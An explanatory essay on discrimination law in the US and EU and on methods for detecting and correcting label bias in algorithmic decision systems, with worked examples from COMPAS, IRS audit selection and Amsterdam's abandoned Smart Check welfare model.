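American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It includes an employer rejecting women on purpose, whether or not a model does the sorting. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group much more than others without sufficient reason. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, a worker claiming disparate impact must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, but still loses if it refused an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

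American regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate deserves scrutiny if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the 2004 experiment, applicants with Black names received callbacks about 6.5 percent of the time and those with white names about 9.7 percent, a ratio of 0.67, which is below four-fifths. If a model invited 80 percent of white-named applicants and 77.9 percent of Black-named ones, the 2.1-point gap would match GPT-3.5 Turbo's, but the ratio would be 0.97. The rule would flag only the first case, although paired résumés show that the name alone made the difference in both.

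Disparate impact has lost much of its official support in the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. An order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue under Title VII themselves. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday must face class-action claims that its software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants, but the judge did not find that it had.

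European Union law makes a similar distinction between *direct* and *indirect discrimination*. Direct discrimination does not require an intention to harm, and the law permits it only in listed exceptions. Indirect discrimination is lawful if it is objectively justified, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate aim, is suitable and necessary for that aim, and does not harm individuals too much. The EU's directive on racial equality does not cover differences in treatment based on nationality as such, but Dutch equality law does.

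Both concepts came up in the childcare benefits case. The data protection authority concluded that the citizenship feature discriminated by nationality without justification, since the tax office could have achieved its aim with less intrusive information. The College voor de Rechten van de Mens found that the selection ratios were enough to presume indirect discrimination by descent. NL Times explains in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) that this shifted the burden of proof to the tax office, which had to show in each complaint that it had not discriminated. Parents could hardly have proved discrimination themselves, because the letters they received gave no indication of how the office had selected them.

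The EU's AI Act also classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires their makers to assess and monitor them, even if no one has complained. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism wanted to go further than assessment. In May 2026 it called on the government to end its current data-driven profiling and restrict any further use, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026).

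## What can be detected and corrected

A developer who has to assess a system for discrimination might hope to find the bias by examining the training data. But the same data can fit several histories. In Northside and Southside, police recorded 3 percent and 1 percent of residents as offenders. Each row of this table would produce exactly those figures:

| Explanation | Offending, Northside | Offending, Southside | Detection, Northside | Detection, Southside |
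|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only detection differs | 10% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Only offending differs | 10% | 3.3% | 30% | 30% |
| Both differ | 10% | 5% | 30% | 20% |

Each row calls for a different correction. If a developer assumes the first row is right, they will triple Southside's predictions relative to Northside's. If the second row is actually right, the correction will make Southside look three times as risky as it is. Only outside information about offending or detection, such as a survey, can show which row is right.

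### Two starting assumptions

Without outside information, a developer has to assume something about how the record relates to the truth. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes two common assumptions. The paper distinguishes the *construct space*, which contains the qualities a decision should depend on, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the *observed space*, which contains measurements of those qualities, such as a questionnaire score.

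The first assumption is "what you see is what you get". It holds that the measurements are accurate enough for the task. Formally, for any two people,

|true difference between them − measured difference| ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The second assumption is "we're all equal", which holds that the groups are alike in the construct space, so any gap between them in the record comes from the measurement.

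Friedler and colleagues call a decision process fair if similar people receive similar decisions. They prove that an algorithm can guarantee this only under the assumption "what you see is what you get". Methods that give groups similar results depend instead on the assumption "we're all equal". In the table, the first row fits "we're all equal", and the second fits "what you see is what you get", at least for comparing the districts. The third row fits neither, and many real datasets probably resemble it.

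Some people adopt the second assumption as a policy rather than a factual claim. They accept that groups differ in exam results, for example, but think a university should disregard differences that come from bad schools. Data cannot refute that position, because it concerns what the university ought to do.

### What each side measured in the COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, with "higher risk" meaning a score of 5 or more:

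| Outcome within two years | Rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | Low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest | Higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest | Low risk | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest | Higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica compared the error rates of COMPAS risk scores for Black and white defendants. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488) as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

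Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, argued that a rating should mean the same thing for Black and white defendants. By that standard COMPAS did fairly well, because 63 percent of the Black defendants it rated as higher risk were arrested again, compared with 59 percent of the white ones.

The two standards conflict because the groups had different rearrest rates, 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. In any table of this kind,

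false positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s,

where r is the group's rearrest rate, v is the share of higher-risk people who have a new arrest, and s is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score rated as higher risk. Suppose v and s are both 60 percent in two groups. A group with a rearrest rate of 50 percent will have a false positive rate of 40 percent, and a group with a rearrest rate of 40 percent will have one of 27 percent. Unless the score makes no false alarms, it cannot satisfy both sides while the rearrest rates differ.

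ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending. ProPublica counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested again within two years. It based this on Northpointe's user guide, which said the score was meant to predict a new offence within two years. If police detect a smaller share of white defendants' offences, some of the 1,139 white defendants in the first row reoffended without being arrested, and both comparisons are wrong. The two sides could not have discovered this error by debating which rates to compare.

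*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), an outside analysis, showed that ProPublica had set the wrong cut-off date for including people in its data. This error inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but hardly changed the error rates. ProPublica itself checked 400 cases and found that it had matched 3.75 percent of them to the wrong criminal record.

Data can also show that the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in two groups, if the labels are equally accurate for both. Of the people COMPAS rated as high risk, 47.5 percent of the women and 61.2 percent of the men had a new arrest within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin adopted gender-specific tools to avoid overestimating women's risk.

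### How much label error would change the verdict

Even when nobody knows how inaccurate the labels are, researchers can calculate how inaccurate they would have to be to overturn a finding. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) presents a method for doing this with risk scores. In its simplest form, the method assumes that police arrest no innocent people and that the labels for Black defendants are correct, but that some white defendants are "hidden recidivists", who reoffended without being caught. Researchers choose a number of hidden recidivists, then calculate the best and worst possible results, depending on which scores those people had.

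Suppose Black and white defendants in Broward County actually reoffended at the same rate. About 12 percent of the white defendants, or 294 people, would then have reoffended without being recorded, leaving 1,194 who did not reoffend. If COMPAS rated all 294 as higher risk, the number of false positives among white defendants falls from 349 to 55, and the false positive rate to 4.6 percent. If COMPAS rated all 294 as low risk, the rate is 349 out of 1,194, or 29 percent. In either case, the rate is far below the 45 percent for Black defendants.

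Even if the groups offended at equal rates, no arrangement of the hidden recidivists would equalise the error rates at this cut-off, and most would widen the gaps. This weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates merely reflect different rates of offending.

Northpointe's defence is also fragile. COMPAS passed a standard test of calibration, but Fogliato and colleagues found that it might fail if 4 percent of white defendants were hidden recidivists, meaning people who reoffended without the data showing it. At 7 percent, it would fail whatever scores those people had. COMPAS would fail a second test with 20 hidden recidivists if all of them had a score of 8, or with 30 if no more than a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be hidden.

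The last two figures describe the worst case, and a score can fail a statistical test while being only slightly miscalibrated. The 4 to 7 percent range is more informative. Since 39 percent of white defendants had a new arrest, that range would mean that police missed 9 to 15 percent of white reoffenders, in addition to any they missed in both groups. The gap in detection was much larger for heroin dealing in Seattle, and there may be no gap for robbery. COMPAS predicts arrests for all kinds of offence, including minor ones, so its calibration for arrests is weak evidence that it is calibrated for offending.

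Label error can also make a score appear biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk. Adding 1,001 hidden white recidivists, or 6.9 percent of all white reoffenders, was enough to make the score calibrated. A state that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias might therefore introduce a bias.

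### Giving some examples more weight

Some corrections deal with one known fault. A police force can leave some of the crimes its patrols discover out of the training data, a university can restrict a model to criteria that experts chose, and a hospital can predict illness instead of cost. Other methods are meant to correct label bias in general, but they require assumptions about what the correct labels are.

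Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, make two. The true labels meet some standard of fairness, such as equal rates of favourable labels in every group. And whoever assigned the recorded labels stayed as close to the truth as possible, given the amount of bias they introduced. In the simplest case it follows that, for everyone in the disadvantaged group,

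true odds of a favourable label = recorded odds × e^λ,

where λ measures the bias. The method finds λ by trial and error:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels.
2. Compare the group's rate of favourable predictions with the overall rate.
3. If the group's rate is too low, increase λ, which gives more weight to the group's favourable examples and less to its unfavourable ones.
4. Retrain the model and repeat.

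In the example of the 200 applicants with identical grades, the panel interviewed 40 of the 100 with European names and 20 of the 100 without. To raise the second group's rate to 40 percent, λ has to be about 0.98. Each interview in that group then has a weight of 0.73 and each rejection 0.27. The 20 interviews count as 14.5 and the 80 rejections as 21.8, so the model learns an interview rate of 14.5 / 36.4, or 40 percent.

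The method changes no labels, which may matter legally, because a court could regard altered labels as falsified data.

Jiang and Nachum tested a method that reweights training examples on pictures of handwritten digits, after changing a fifth of the training labels to "2". An ordinary model correctly classified 88.2 percent of new pictures and the reweighted model 96.2 percent, close to the 97.9 percent for a model trained on correct labels. But they had given the method the correct share of 2s, 10 percent, and nobody can supply the equivalent figure for reoffending.

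On the COMPAS data, reweighting reduced a measure of unequal prediction rates from 0.20 to 0.02, while the share of predictions that differed from the arrest record rose from 31.5 to 35.4 percent. The additional mismatches could be the reweighted model's mistakes or errors in the record.

The method also assumes that bias changes the odds by the same factor for everyone in a group, which is not true of unequal detection. Suppose police miss half of a group's offences, whoever commits them. A person with a true risk of 10 percent will have a recorded risk of 5 percent, and correcting it means multiplying the odds by 2.1. A person with a true risk of 90 percent will have a recorded risk of 45 percent, and correcting it means multiplying the odds by 11, so no single value of λ can correct both.

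### Fairness constraints as a way back to the truth

A developer can also restrict training to models that treat groups alike in some respect. This constraint normally makes a model less accurate on the recorded labels, but Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that it can make the model more accurate on the true ones.

Suppose a university has 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group B, and biased assessors label half of its suitable applicants as unsuitable:

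| Group B applicants | Truly suitable | Labelled suitable |
|---|---|---|
| 50 with strong applications | 40 | 20 |
| 50 with weak applications | 10 | 5 |

The best rule is to accept the strong applicants, but most of those in group B now have an unfavourable label. An ordinary model will therefore reject everyone in group B, because doing so conflicts with 25 labels, while accepting the strong applicants conflicts with 35.

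The data also include 300 applicants from group A, all correctly labelled. Suitable applicants make up 120 of the 150 with strong applications and 30 of the 150 with weak ones. The developer imposes *equal opportunity*, which requires the model to accept the same share of the applicants labelled suitable in each group. The best rule meets this condition despite the bias, because it accepts 20 of the 25 in group B and 120 of the 150 in group A, or 80 percent of each. A model that rejects everyone in B could meet the condition only by rejecting everyone in A as well. This would conflict with 175 labels, compared with 95 for the best rule, so training will produce the best rule.

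The constraint works because the assessors mislabelled suitable applicants at random, which left the proportion with strong applications unchanged. Under Blum and Stangl's conditions, it works for any amount of such bias short of mislabelling every suitable applicant, provided group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a third of people.

Other constraints fail in the same example, including *equalised odds*, which also requires equal false positive rates. According to the biased labels, the best rule wrongly accepts 30 of 75 unsuitable applicants in group B but 30 of 150 in group A, so the constraint would exclude it.

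Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other in a group's rate. Suppose a group has 100 suitable and 300 unsuitable people, and 200 of the unsuitable ones are missing from the data. If assessors then mislabel 50 of the suitable people as unsuitable, 50 of the 200 people in the data will be labeled suitable. This is 25 percent, the same as the true rate, so a method that compares the rates will find nothing to correct.

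The proof assumes that the groups are equally suitable and that the best rule is equally accurate for both. Suppose only 20 of the 100 applicants in group B had strong applications, and strong and weak applicants had the same chances of being suitable as before. The best rule would then accept 16 of the 32 suitable people in group B, or 50 percent. It would still accept 80 percent of the suitable people in group A, so equal opportunity would exclude it. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other kinds of data and model, but the result still holds only if the most accurate model is already fair.

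### Random audits

An agency can replace some of these assumptions with evidence by checking a random sample of cases. Random selection removes the problem of selective labels because the sample includes people officials would not normally investigate.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, but chooses most audits by predicted risk. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) used data on more than 148 million returns and 780,000 audits from 2014, according to the Miami Herald. Tax returns don't state race, so the researchers inferred it from names and addresses. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection methods did not use race.

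Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds* reports that over three-quarters of the gap came from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-income workers. Black taxpayers made 21 percent of the claims but received 43 percent of the audits of claimants, according to Nonprofit Quarterly, so a Black claimant was about 2.8 times as likely to face an audit as another claimant. Black taxpayers are also more likely to claim the credit, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other people, but this accounts for a smaller share of the gap.

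Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to test other ways of choosing returns. They found that the gap among claimants came largely from a decision to look for overclaimed credits rather than other kinds of underpayment. They estimate that targeting total unpaid tax, with the same number of claimants audited, would reduce the Black share of audits and uncover more unpaid tax. It would also make each audit more expensive, because the IRS would examine more business income.

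Random audits are a better basis for a correction than assuming that all groups underpay tax equally, but they are accurate only if auditors find errors equally well in every group. An agency also needs around 3,500 random audits in each group to estimate a violation rate of about 10 percent to within one percentage point. The method suits tax returns better than crime, since police cannot search random homes to find out who uses drugs.

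### Amsterdam's Smart Check

From 2021, Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications that might need investigation. The city knew what had gone wrong elsewhere and tried to make the model fair. Its official entry for the model, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, lists separate assessments of the model's effects on privacy and human rights, as well as an ethical guide.

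Amsterdam's welfare model used 15 features that the city did not consider sensitive, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a critical commentary. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature so that staff can see why a score is high. Early tests showed bias against migrants and men, and the city reweighted the training data to correct it.

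The city then tried Smart Check on real applications. In 2025, Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation based on several versions of the model and pilot data that the city had released. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's copy, the pilot found the system neither fair nor effective. Some bias remained, including bias against women, and the city abandoned the project. According to The Digital Speaker, the model now unfairly targeted women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the groups it had first targeted. The register lists September 2023 as the end date.

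The reversal could mean that the correction was too strong, or that new applicants differed from the people in the training data. Chance may also have contributed. If a model wrongly flags 20 percent of honest applicants in each of two groups, the rates in samples of 100 honest applicants from each group will differ by five percentage points or more about four times in ten. A developer who removes a gap from one sample can therefore expect some gap in the next.

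Amsterdam's experience is only one case, but it shows the risk of relying on a correction that has worked only on old data. The pilot was useful because it exposed the problem before the city adopted the model permanently.

### Data rules in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger people's safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act singles out feedback loops, where a system's output influences its future input. It also lets providers use sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict conditions, if they cannot find or correct a bias without it.

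The European Commission's proposed postponement also covers these data rules. It would delay them until December 2027 at the latest, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act does not say how to measure bias in data. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" that combines separate measures of underrepresentation, label bias and how well features reveal group membership. They measure the last by training a second model to guess each person's group from the other features and calculating its AUC. They report that, in a case study of widely used datasets, the profile helped predict which models would discriminate and whether a correction would help. They describe it as a proof of concept.

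The measures use only the dataset, which makes them easy to apply but limits what they can show about labels. Police records from Northside and Southside would be identical under all three explanations in the table, so any measure calculated from those records alone would give the same result for each. A high reading could give a provider reason to look for outside evidence, but a low one would not prove that the labels are accurate.
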